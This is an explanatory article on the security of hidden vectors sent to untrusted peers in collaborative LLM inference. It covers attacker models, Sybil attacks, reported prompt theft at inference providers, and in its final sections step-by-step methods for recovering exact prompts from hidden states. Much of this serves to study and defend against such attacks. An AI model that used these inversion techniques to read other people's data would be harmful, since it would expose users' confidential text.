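# Security of Latent Vectors Sent to Untrusted Peers While the Router and Codebook Stay Private

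## What is sent to peers and what is kept back

Collaborative inference runs an AI model that is too large for one computer by dividing the work among several, often over the public internet and among strangers. Inference means using a trained model to produce an answer. The main reason to share the work is memory. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up 352 GB at 16 bits each. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Petals* that holding the model would take 44 machines with 8 GB of graphics memory each, or 22 if the parameters were compressed to 8 bits.

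Joining such a swarm is easy. The program SwarmLLM, for example, connects a new user's computer to its public swarm on the first run, without configuration. Someone who sends data into an open swarm therefore cannot reliably tell who owns the other machines, and the owner of an ordinary machine can read whatever it processes. One proposed remedy is to send the other machines only vectors, which are lists of numbers, and to keep back the components that tie the vectors to words and choose which machine does which part of the work. The requester is the party that owns the private input and keeps those components. A peer is a third-party computer that computes on the vectors it receives and that the requester does not trust with the input.

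### From text to vectors and back

Suppose a clinic wants a model to summarise a short note about a patient. The clinic's computer first splits the note into 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

The embedding table gives each token its first vector. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and in the clinic's model each row is a list of 4,096 numbers, a length called the model's width. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the table holds about 131 million numbers, a small share of a large model. Looking up the note retrieves 50 rows, or 204,800 numbers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download, including the embedding table.

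The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the clinic's model). Each layer takes in one vector per token and returns one vector of the same length per token. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mapping from *s* × *h* numbers to *s* × *h* numbers, where *s* is the number of tokens and *h* is the width. Inside the layer, a step called attention lets each token's vector draw on those of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at the position of the word "insulin" also carries information about earlier words in the note. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is a hidden vector, also called a latent, an activation or a hidden state.

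The output layer turns the last token's hidden vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. This matters for privacy because each token of the answer also becomes an input.

Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace a layer's single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts. Only a few experts process each token, so the model's capacity can grow without a proportional rise in computation per token, as the Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains. The experts develop their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router, which selects the experts for each token. The router is small, usually one matrix that produces a score for each expert from the token's hidden vector.

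The last component, the codebook, is a finite list of reference vectors, each with an index. The software turns a continuous vector into a symbol by recording the index of the nearest reference vector, and converts the symbol back into a vector by looking up that index. With 1,024 entries, an index takes 10 bits. Codebooks are common in image and sound models. An ordinary text model has no separate codebook, but its embedding table serves a similar purpose, with the rows as reference vectors and the token numbers as indices. So a requester who wants a private codebook has to add one or train a model whose embedding table nobody else holds.

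### Peers that hold layers

Petals, the system that Borzunov and colleagues built, divides the model by depth. Each server holds several consecutive layers. The user's computer keeps the embedding table and the output layer, and before a session it finds a chain of servers that together hold every layer. For BLOOM, the local part has 3.6 billion parameters, about 2 percent of the model, and needs 12 GB of RAM. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that still uses this method, putting layers 0 to 15 on one machine and layers 16 to 31 on the next, with activations flowing between them.

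The same division would suit the clinic's 32-layer model. The clinic keeps the note, the token numbers, the embedding table and the output layer. The first peer receives the 50 embedding vectors and runs layers 0 to 15. The second peer receives 50 hidden vectors, runs layers 16 to 31 and returns its output to the clinic, which computes the next token. Petals compresses the vectors it sends to about half their 16-bit size, so each transfer would be roughly 205 KB. The note is about 200 bytes, at about four characters per token. Each transfer is therefore about a thousand times larger than the text it represents, and there is no reason to assume that the text can't be recovered from it.

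During a session, each peer also stores the attention keys and values, intermediate results that it computes from every past token and reuses for the next one. Each new token of the summary reaches the first peer as another row of the embedding table, so that peer receives nearly the whole summary as well as the note. If a peer fails, the user's computer sends all previous inputs to a replacement, so another untrusted peer then has the full record.

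Borzunov and colleagues call it an important limitation that peers serving the first layers can recover the input tokens. They advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or to set up an isolated swarm. In the clinic's case, the first peer receives 50 rows of a table that anyone can download, so it can recover the tokens by looking up the rows. The Petals README warns, "Please do not use the public swarm to process sensitive data," and adds that peers may also be able to recover the model's outputs or alter them. The peer with the final layers returns vectors from which a public output layer computes the next token, and that peer can run the output layer as easily as the clinic can.

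According to a comment in the sample code on the Petals package page, embeddings and prompts are on the user's own device. This is accurate about where the software stores them, but it should not reassure the clinic, because the embedding table is public and keeping a copy locally does not prevent a peer from having one.

### Peers that hold experts

A mixture-of-experts model offers another way to divide the work, since the experts make up most of its size and each token needs only a few of them. When the experts are on different machines, the tokens' vectors must be sent to them. In *Federation of Experts*, Abdurrahman, Deng and colleagues identify this traffic as a significant bottleneck in distributed systems.

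In the version most favourable to privacy, the clinic would keep the embedding table, the attention steps, the routers and the output layer. Sixteen peers would each hold 4 of the 64 experts in every layer. At each layer, the clinic's router picks two experts for each token. The clinic sends the token's vector to the peers that hold those experts, then combines the results before going on to the next layer. No peer receives the note as an ordered block of 50 vectors.

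A peer that receives a small share of the tokens at each layer can still receive a large share of the note over all the layers. If the router spread its choices evenly, a given peer would get about 6 of the 50 tokens at each layer, or about 195 vectors over 32 layers. If the choices were also independent from one layer to the next, about 49 of the 50 tokens would pass through that peer at least once. Real routers do not choose evenly or independently, so these figures are only an illustration.

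Keeping the routers at the clinic is also slow. The router at one layer needs the results of the experts at the layer before, so every new token requires 32 round trips between clinic and peers. Mesh LLM, the program that McKelvey describes, admits only peers with a round trip of 80 milliseconds or less to its split models. At that limit, the clinic would wait about 2.6 seconds per token for the network alone. Petals, with far fewer exchanges per token, ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 servers across Europe and North America.

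Existing projects differ in how close they come to this arrangement.

- JustVugg, in *lumabri*, offers software to run huge mixture-of-experts models "from a swarm of peers". That description leaves open where the router runs, and whether the peers compute on vectors or only supply the weights of experts for the user's own machine to run. The difference is large. In the second case no hidden vector would leave the user's machine, although a request for a particular expert would still reveal that the router had picked it. The engine underneath, which JustVugg, in *colibrì*, presents as a program for a single computer, keeps the part of the model that every token uses in memory and reads experts from disk when needed, and such an engine could be extended in either direction.
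- For mixture-of-experts models, Mesh LLM gives each machine the full shared part of the model plus a subset of the experts, and assigns each session to one machine. No vectors cross the network during inference. The machine that serves the session does everything, including the routing, so a peer in that role receives the request itself.
- Gensyn has a router that runs locally on the user's side and chooses among peers. Its "experts" are complete models, with labels such as coding or mathematics, and not subnetworks inside one model.

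This design pattern takes its local embedding step from systems like Petals, its division by experts from distributed mixture-of-experts models, and its local router from systems like Gensyn's, then adds a private codebook. It is not an established product and has no specification or security record of its own. The table compares it with the Petals arrangement for the clinic's note.

| | Peers hold layers (Petals) | Peers hold experts (the composite design) |
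|---|---|---|
| Text and token numbers | Clinic | Clinic |
| Embedding table | Clinic has a copy; public if the model is open-weight | Clinic, with a private codebook |
| Attention | Peers | Clinic |
| Router | On the peer that runs the layer, if the model has experts | Clinic |
| Feed-forward networks or experts | Peers | Peers |
| Output layer | Clinic has a copy; public if the model is open-weight | Clinic |
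| What one peer receives for the note | All 50 vectors, at one layer boundary | About 6 vectors at each of 32 layers |

### The safety argument

The case for sending confidential material through such a system rests on four premises.

1. A peer that receives only vectors does not receive the text.
2. Reading the vectors requires a codebook or a coordinate system that the peer lacks and cannot rebuild.
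3. The routing stays hidden from the peers and reveals nothing about the input.
4. No single peer sees enough to reconstruct the input.

Conclusion: the input stays confidential.

Premise 1 accurately describes what crosses the network, but it proves very little. Morse code is not text either, and anyone with the table can read it. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, that the peer does not have the secret coordinate system and cannot work it out. A coordinate system here is the set of axes that gives the 4,096 numbers in a vector their meaning. A requester could, for instance, rotate every vector with a secret matrix, which changes all the numbers but preserves the distances and angles between vectors. The requester can keep the matrix from the peer, but whether the peer can work it out depends on what else the peer's operator knows, including any notes whose vectors the operator has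 already seen.

Premise 3 concerns a different leak, in which the pattern of which peers get work might reveal the note's topic even if every vector were unreadable. This pattern can be "hidden" only in part, because a peer that receives a vector learns that the router picked one of its experts.

Premise 4 is needed only if the vectors can be read, since the number of unreadable vectors a peer holds would not matter. It also assumes that peers do not pool what they receive, and the 49 tokens out of 50 in the clinic's example suggest that it may fail even for a single peer.

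"Confidential" in the conclusion also needs a definition. It could mean that nobody can restore the note's exact wording, or that nobody can learn anything from the note, such as the diagnosis. The second standard is much harder to meet. For example, a peer in the Petals arrangement can count the vectors and learn that the note has 50 tokens, whatever codebook is used.

### What there is to protect

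The argument covers only the input, but the requester also needs the answer to be confidential and correct. In the clinic's case, the input is the note, including any names and diagnoses. Qu and colleagues point out that prompts often hold personal details and that well-made prompts have commercial value. The answer deserves the same protection, because a summary of a confidential note is also confidential. Secrecy doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, since a peer could return false results for vectors it cannot read.

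The codebook and the router are worth protecting mainly because the security argument depends on keeping them private. Exposing them would do more damage than exposing a single note, because a peer that recovers the codebook may be able to read every vector it has recorded under that codebook and every one it receives until the clinic changes the codebook.

This design protects model weights less than any other asset. A peer has to hold the weights of the layers or experts it runs, which is why Qu and colleagues consider proprietary models unsuited to collaborative inference and concentrate on open ones. Theft is not a concern with an open-weight model because its developers have already published the weights. But those weights include the embedding table and the routers, so a clinic that uses the model unchanged and keeps these components back is withholding only its own copies of public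 files.

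## The untrusted peer: what it sees, knows and can do

The safety of the clinic's note depends on who controls the peers and what those people already have. The attacker is whoever controls a peer, which is usually the machine's owner but can also be an intruder who has broken into an honest owner's machine.

### What reaches the peer

A peer's operator can copy the vectors that arrive, the weights stored on the machine and the results it returns. The operator can also see when each request arrives and, unless a relay hides it, the sender's network address. A clinic's address suggests that the vectors represent medical text, which helps an attacker choose what text to train on.

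Ordinary network encryption doesn't prevent any of this. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, hides the vectors from anyone between the two endpoints, such as an internet provider, the owner of a Wi-Fi network or a relay. But the peer is one of the endpoints. It has to decrypt the vectors before it can compute with them, and its operator can then read them in memory.

Commercial gateways that pass customers' requests on to AI models already have this problem. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* explains that such a gateway ends the encrypted connection, so it can read everything in plain text, including keys and other credentials, even if the customer's connection is properly encrypted. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* covers an April 2026 study by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and elsewhere,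 who found gateways that stole credentials, inserted malicious instructions and took cryptocurrency from a test wallet.

### Types of attacker

Attackers differ in how they behave, what they know about the model, which inputs they can match to vectors and whether they work with others. A known pair is an input, or its original vector, together with the protected vector the attacker saw for it. A protected vector is one the requester has changed using a secret, such as a codebook or a rotation.

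| Axis | Attacker type | What the attacker has or does | How a peer's operator gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Semi-honest | Follows the protocol, but keeps and studies everything received | Logs what the machine processes anyway |
| | Malicious | May also depart from the protocol | Runs modified software |
| Model knowledge | Exact-weights | Every weight, including the parts the requester runs | Downloads the open-weight model |
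| | Related-model | A similar model, such as the public original of one that the requester has trained further | Downloads the original |
| | No-model | Only the layers or experts on the peer | Has no other access, because the rest is unpublished |
| Known pairs | No-pairs | Protected vectors alone | Receives requests from strangers |
| | Known-pair | Some inputs with their protected vectors | Recognises standard wording, or obtains a copy of a note |
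| | Chosen-input | Protected vectors for text of the attacker's own choice | Runs a client with the same secret, or sends the requester text to process |
| Cooperation | Lone | What one peer receives | Runs one peer |
| | Colluding | What several peers receive, pooled | Runs, pays or breaks into several |

A semi-honest peer can read the vectors without breaking the protocol. It returns correct results on time, so the requester cannot tell it from an honest one. A malicious peer can also return altered vectors, either to corrupt the answer or to see how the requester's next vectors change.

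The axes affect one another. If the clinic uses an open-weight model and adds no secret of its own, an exact-weights attacker can run any text through a copy of the model and record the vectors, collecting as many matched examples as computing time allows. A secret codebook or rotation stops this, because the public model no longer produces the vectors that the clinic sends. The attacker then has to find known pairs elsewhere, and a clinic has many possible sources. Its letters begin with the same heading. A patient may hold a copy of a note that the clinic's software has processed. If that software also summarises incoming email, anyone who writes to the clinic can submit chosen inputs.

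In an open swarm, an attacker can submit chosen inputs more directly. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, consider a semi-honest attacker who runs both a client and a server in a system like Petals. The attacker types text into the client, collects the resulting vectors at the server, and trains on these examples to read vectors from other users. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model beyond the two modules on their own machine. Luo and colleagues consider three versions of this attacker. The best-equipped has unlimited queries and sample text from the same domain as the target, such as other medical notes. The second has unlimited queries but text from a different domain, and the third has few queries and no sample text.

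In its simple form, this method works if all clients share one codebook but fails if every requester has a different one, because the attacker's client then produces vectors under the attacker's codebook instead of the clinic's.

These distinctions can determine whether a defence appears to work. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) tested several attackers against GPT-2, a small language model, split after its sixth layer. The attackers recovered between 1.7 and 58.6 percent of 32-token passages exactly, depending on what they could observe, what they knew and how much effort the attack took. The highest figure doesn't apply to the clinic, because that attacker also saw gradients, the correction signals that a server returns only during training. A report that a protection "reduces recovery to 2 percent" therefore means little unless it also specifies the attacker.

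### Which part is the key?

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through staff, manuals and captured equipment, and anyone who relies on a secret design has to build a new one after each leak. A key is much easier to replace. It should also be random, so that nobody can work it out from other information.

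The clinic therefore has to identify which part of its system can serve as the key. The text, the model and the method of dividing the work cannot, and the router and codebook can only under certain conditions.

A router and embedding table published with an open-weight model are not secret. The clinic can train its own copies further and keep them private, which turns an exact-weights attacker into a related-model attacker. Politis and Pappas measured how much this helped in their GPT-2 experiment. Using the hidden vectors and only the public original of the client's layers, an attacker recovered 94.2 percent of tokens and 13.7 percent of complete passages. An attacker with the privately trained layers recovered 94.8 percent of tokens and 20.2 percent of complete passages. Withholding the trained weights therefore still left most of the text exposed. The extra training used only 128 short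 passages, so a model trained much further from its original could give more protection.

If a component ships inside every copy of an app, an attacker can install the app and read the component from their own computer's memory. Encrypting the file on disk only delays this, since the app has to contain whatever it needs to decrypt the file. Licensed DVD players, for example, contained decryption keys, and in 1999 programmers extracted one from a software player and released a program that unlocked the discs. A shared codebook would also let every user of the app mount a chosen-input attack, and one leak would expose every requester.

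A secret best fits Kerckhoffs's principle when each requester generates it at random, keeps it on its own machines and replaces it often. A rotation can meet this standard, because the clinic's software could generate a new one for each note from a random 32-byte number. A codebook trained together with a model is harder to replace, because a new one may require retraining the model. Even a fresh random secret may fail as a key, because an attacker may still be able to work it out from the vectors.

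### The chance of meeting an attacker

Suppose an attacker runs 10 percent of the peers in a swarm, and a request crosses 8 peers chosen at random. Each peer has a 90 percent chance of not being the attacker's, so the request avoids the attacker entirely with probability 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 percent. It therefore has about a 57 percent chance of crossing at least one of the attacker's peers. In general, if the attacker runs a share *f* of the peers and the request crosses *k* of them, this chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

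In the Petals arrangement, an attacker needs only one such peer, because each peer in the chain receives a vector for every token. The design that distributes experts makes it more likely that an attacker holds at least one peer. With the same 10 percent, the attacker has an 81 percent chance of holding at least one of the clinic's 16 peers. Dividing the experts more finely reduces what each peer receives but involves more strangers.

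If the clinic picks eight new peers for each note, the risk grows with every note sent, and the chance that at least one of five notes reaches the attacker is over 98 percent. Keeping the same eight peers holds the risk at 57 percent, but the attacker then sees either all of the notes or none.

An attacker can also raise the 10 percent by joining under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. This is easy because open swarms identify a participant by a cryptographic key that any computer can generate in a fraction of a second. The table shows the attack's effect on a swarm with 900 honest peers if the software picks among identities at random.

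| False identities | Attacker's share | At least one of 8 peers | At least two of 8 peers | At least one of 16 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 57% | 19% | 81% |
| 300 | 25% | 90% | 63% | 99% |
| 900 | 50% | 99.6% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The fourth column matters if the requester splits each vector so that one peer's part is useless alone. Splitting protects against an attacker with one identity, but an attacker with several false identities can collect several parts. The attacker needs enough hardware to serve the requests that arrive, although many identities can share one machine while traffic is light.

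Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose to let such newcomers in safely through an Open Inference Market, where owners of idle graphics cards run AI models for paying strangers. The market holds back each worker's pay for some days and reruns randomly selected jobs to check them. Cheating is unprofitable if *pd*(*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*, where *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the cheating, *B* the worker's deposit, *E* the pay held back and *g* the gain from cheating. With a seven-day delay and 90 percent detection, about 0.3 audits per worker per day are enough. New identities start with no pay held back and face frequent audits, so Lin and Zhang conclude that Sybil attacks gain nothing.

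That conclusion applies to workers who return false results. A worker who copies the prompt and returns the right answer passes every audit, so *d* is zero for copying and no deposit or audit rate can satisfy the inequality. The deposit for a new identity's first job is only about 11 percent of one payment, so a patient worker can join many times, copy prompts and still be paid for the work.

Real systems also tend to favour peers that are fast, nearby or cheap over peers picked at random. An attacker who values the data more than the fee can therefore improve its chances of being chosen by offering fast, nearby machines at a low price.

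### What operators have done with data

The clearest evidence that this happens comes from a test by the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that the company's researchers had planted traceable secrets in two million AI prompts and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and privacy settings had been ignored. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the researchers sent AI services prompts containing unique web links and fake login credentials between July and November, then watched for anyone who used them. Since each secret appeared in only one place, its use showed that someone had read that prompt.

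Intruders had been copying data from three companies that run AI models for others, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew. In the largest breach, researchers sent the provider a couple of hundred fake Amazon cloud keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request, including those the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. One attacker, working from a single rented server, used secrets taken from two of the providers, so those two companies were in effect colluding peers, though they had never agreed to collude.

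Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace for AI computing, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, which makes them the closest match to the peers in an open swarm. One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. Customers could not always know that their prompts were reaching these sellers. For example, one of the planted keys had gone to a different gateway, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

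The researchers also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab, which they did not name, had opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent the provider from storing the prompt. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that several days later the Chinese lab MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and had found no other disclosure to third parties. Evidently, an operator can use automated systems to read customers' data against their instructions, for a purpose it considers protective.

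OpenRouter, a gateway that many customers use to reach such providers, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said it had removed three providers, withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (some only as a precaution) and notified all customers who might be affected. It reported no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter did not name the removed providers, but Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. These may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

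Other operators disclosed incidents in the same month.

- Together AI said that one of its coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. As Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes, an intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts that the company had kept from software testing.
- Fireworks AI had its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from the note-taking service Notion, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported.
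- NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder could have watched users' requests on one server, even those in the confidential mode that relies on enclaves (hardware-protected areas of a machine).

None of this measures how often operators misuse data. The planted secrets reveal only readers who act on them, so someone who quietly stores prompts would not appear in the results. These services also received readable text, which a thief can search for passwords at once. Stolen vectors need an inversion attack first, and the Dragos researchers did not test for that. But a thief can keep the vectors until a better attack or a leaked codebook makes them readable.

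A requester could run the same test on a swarm by planting a fake key in the text before turning it into vectors. If someone used the key, the requester would know that the text had leaked and, if only the vectors had left the requester's machines, that someone had probably inverted them. If nobody used it, the requester would learn very little.

### Sorting jobs by what a worker may read

Lin and Zhang accept that the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts it receives. Their market divides jobs into three tiers and limits which jobs such a machine gets.

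- Public jobs may go to outside workers, but only if the requester has explicitly agreed that outside machines can read them.
- Sensitive jobs stay on devices that the requester trusts or on machines that the market's operator provides.
- Confidential jobs have to wait until enclaves and attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave is running, are mature enough for a clearly defined threat.

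The tiers also cover a gap in the market's financial deterrent. Lin and Zhang count only the computing cost that a cheating worker saves, and note that a worker who resells prompts could gain more. Restricting outside workers to public jobs leaves them little worth selling. But even an honest audit adds another reader and another copy of the input, because the market has to keep the original for a time, under restricted access, to run the job again.

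Under these rules, the clinic could not send its note to a stranger's machine as text. The clinic might argue that a job containing only hidden vectors belongs in the public tier, because the worker never receives the prompt. Whether that is right depends on how much of the prompt the worker can recover from the vectors.

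## Recovering the exact text from hidden vectors

A peer that has the model's weights and receives a vector for every token can usually recover the prompt word for word. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) did this for at least 99.7 percent of 1,000 prompts on each of two open-weight models, typically in about two minutes for a 50-token prompt. If the clinic uses an open-weight model unchanged, it therefore cannot rely on the first premise of the safety argument, that a peer receiving only vectors does not receive the text.

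### Injective and invertible

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If a language model is injective, no two prompts produce the same hidden vectors, so the vectors contain enough information to identify the prompt. Every injective function is invertible in the sense that each output comes from only one input, but an attacker also needs a way to find that input in a reasonable time.

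Injectivity means that only one prompt fits the vectors, but it does not provide a method for finding that prompt. An attacker might still have to search through every possible prompt, and the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, allows about 10<sup>255</sup> prompts of 50 tokens. RSA encryption relies on a similar difficulty. Each product of two prime numbers comes from only one pair of primes, but finding the pair is very slow when the primes are very large.

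*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are "almost surely" injective on prompts. In these models, which include the clinic's, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. "Almost surely" means with probability one. Exceptions exist, but the chance that randomly chosen starting weights lead to one is zero. The result was not obvious, because several steps inside a layer discard information when applied to arbitrary vectors. Normalisation, for instance, gives the same result for a vector and its double. But prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed list, so the model processes only a tiny selection of all possible vectors.

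In symbols, if *s* and *s′* are different prompts, then **r**(*s*; *θ*) ≠ **r**(*s′*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's weights and **r** is the hidden vector of the prompt's last token. So in principle the last token's vector alone identifies the whole prompt. The theorem has four main assumptions.

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Most activation functions in current models qualify. ReLU, which is common in older models, has a sharp corner and does not.
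- The weights start as random numbers from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore needed only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the layers, so that the last vector is just that token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they set the attention so that the last position copies information from the first token that differs. Since the distance is not zero for these weights, random starting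 weights have zero probability of making the two vectors equal. The same holds for all pairs at once because the number of prompts is finite.

The rest of the proof shows that training has zero probability of moving the weights to a point where two prompts collide. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

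Real models do not fully meet these assumptions. Developers usually train with Adam, which is more elaborate than plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to smooth methods including Adam, but only for idealised training without rounding. The proof also does not directly cover mixture-of-experts models, because a router that picks two experts switches abruptly between experts as the weights change. Above all, the theorem guarantees that two vectors differ but not by how much, and a difference smaller than a computer's rounding error would be useless to an attacker.

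Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and measured the distance between every pair of vectors, about 5 billion comparisons per model and layer. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the resulting vectors. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

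### Matching one token at a time

The attack that Thomas and colleagues tested avoids the search through 10<sup>255</sup> prompts because a decoder-only model processes text in one direction. The first vector depends only on the first token, the second only on the first two, and so on. A peer can therefore work out the tokens one at a time, in order.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "patient", "needs" and "insulin", and the clinic's note is "patient needs insulin". The peer receives three vectors and has a copy of the layers that produced them.

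1. The peer runs each of the three words through its copy and compares the results with the first vector. Only "patient" matches, so the peer fixes it as the first word.
2. It runs "patient" followed by each of the three words, and compares the results with the second vector. "Needs" matches.
3. It runs "patient needs" followed by each of the three words, and compares the results with the third vector. "Insulin" matches, which completes the note.

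The table shows the same steps with invented distances.

| Step | Texts the peer runs | Distance from the received vector | Word fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | patient; needs; insulin | 0.02; 31; 28 | patient |
| 2 | patient patient; patient needs; patient insulin | 27; 0.03; 30 | needs |
| 3 | patient needs patient; patient needs needs; patient needs insulin | 33; 29; 0.02 | insulin |

The peer ran nine texts, although 27 three-word notes are possible. A fourth word would add three runs but triple the number of possible notes to 81. In general, recovering a prompt of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens takes at most *V* × *N* runs, compared with *V*<sup>*N*</sup> for a search through all prompts. For a 50-token prompt and Llama 3.1's vocabulary, *V* × *N* is 6,412,800.

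The distances of 0.02 and 0.03 in the table are above zero because two computers rarely get identical results from the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and results vary more between different processor models.

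Thomas and colleagues deal with this by accepting a token if the L1 distance between the two vectors, the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, is below a threshold. If no token gets below it, they take the closest one. They tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 separate prompts, which a real attacker could do in advance with any public text. The threshold works only if wrong tokens produce much larger distances than rounding errors do. If two tokens passed at every position, the number of possible texts would double with each token, reaching about 10<sup>15</sup> for a 50-token prompt.

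Several million runs would still take many hours. Thomas and colleagues shortened the search by having a language model rank the tokens by how likely they were to come next, then trying the most likely first. On average, they found the right token after about 100 attempts, so a 50-token prompt needed about 5,000 runs. They also reused the calculations for tokens they had already recovered. Together, these changes cut the time to about two minutes.

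Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were web texts of at most 50 tokens, published after the models' training data ended so that the ranking model could not have memorised them. The vectors came from six layers, from the first to the 26th. The attack recovered all 1,000 Gemma prompts exactly at every layer tested. For Llama, it recovered all the prompts at the first four layers tested, 99.9 percent at layer 21 and 99.7 percent at layer 26. In smaller tests on prompts of more than 200 tokens, it again recovered nearly everything.

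The few mistakes came mostly from the ranking. When a prompt contained an odd line break, a stray hyphen or an accidentally repeated word, the attacker could accept a likely token just inside the threshold before trying the right one. Searching the full vocabulary would avoid these mistakes but take longer.

In the Petals arrangement, the attack would also reveal the answer, because a peer would already have recovered all the text before each new token.

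### SipIt and later tests

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into a similar attack, SipIt, which also recovers the text one token at a time. It differs mainly in how it chooses which tokens to try first. SipIt calculates how a candidate's embedding would have to change to bring its hidden vector closer to the received one, then tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the result, instead of those a language model rates as likely. It can therefore recover text that no language model would predict, such as passwords. SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts for GPT-2 Small, ten of which consisted of random tokens. A 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when the program tried tokens in random order.

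SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, after Nikolaou and colleagues had compressed the weights to 4 bits. It tried only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per token. Each prompt took about nine minutes on Llama, considerably longer than with the attack by Thomas and colleagues, but the two times are hard to compare because the hardware and settings differed.

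Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published SipIt program on GPT-2's last layer and recovered all 100 ten-token prompts, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also built a slower attack that searches among continuous vectors and picks a real token only at the end. It recovered between 66.9 and 97.5 percent of prompts exactly, depending mainly on how many candidates it checked. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 prompts with another method that used the whole sequence of vectors.

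With Słowikowski and Majewski's slower attack, an attacker can also tell whether the recovered text is right without seeing the original. When they ran a correct text through the model, the result matched the received vectors almost perfectly. After one wrong token, the error jumped and kept growing, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. Most of the wrong tokens were common words such as "the" and "of", while the attack almost perfectly recovered the words that carried the meaning, so a clinic could not count on a mistake to hide the name of a drug.

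Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or sends hidden vectors is handling the user's text and should have the data-protection duties that come with it. By that standard, turning the clinic's note into vectors would not make it eligible for the public tier of Lin and Zhang's market.

### Larger models and private adapters

The exact attacks above have been shown only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues worked with models of 65 to 70 billion in their paper on collaborative inference, which appeared in the same year as the attack by Thomas and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues write in *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of their work, that to their knowledge nobody had described their attack before. Qu and colleagues do describe the same token-by-token matching and argue that it would recover the prompt perfectly, but they reject it as intractable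 because it could require running a large model once for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

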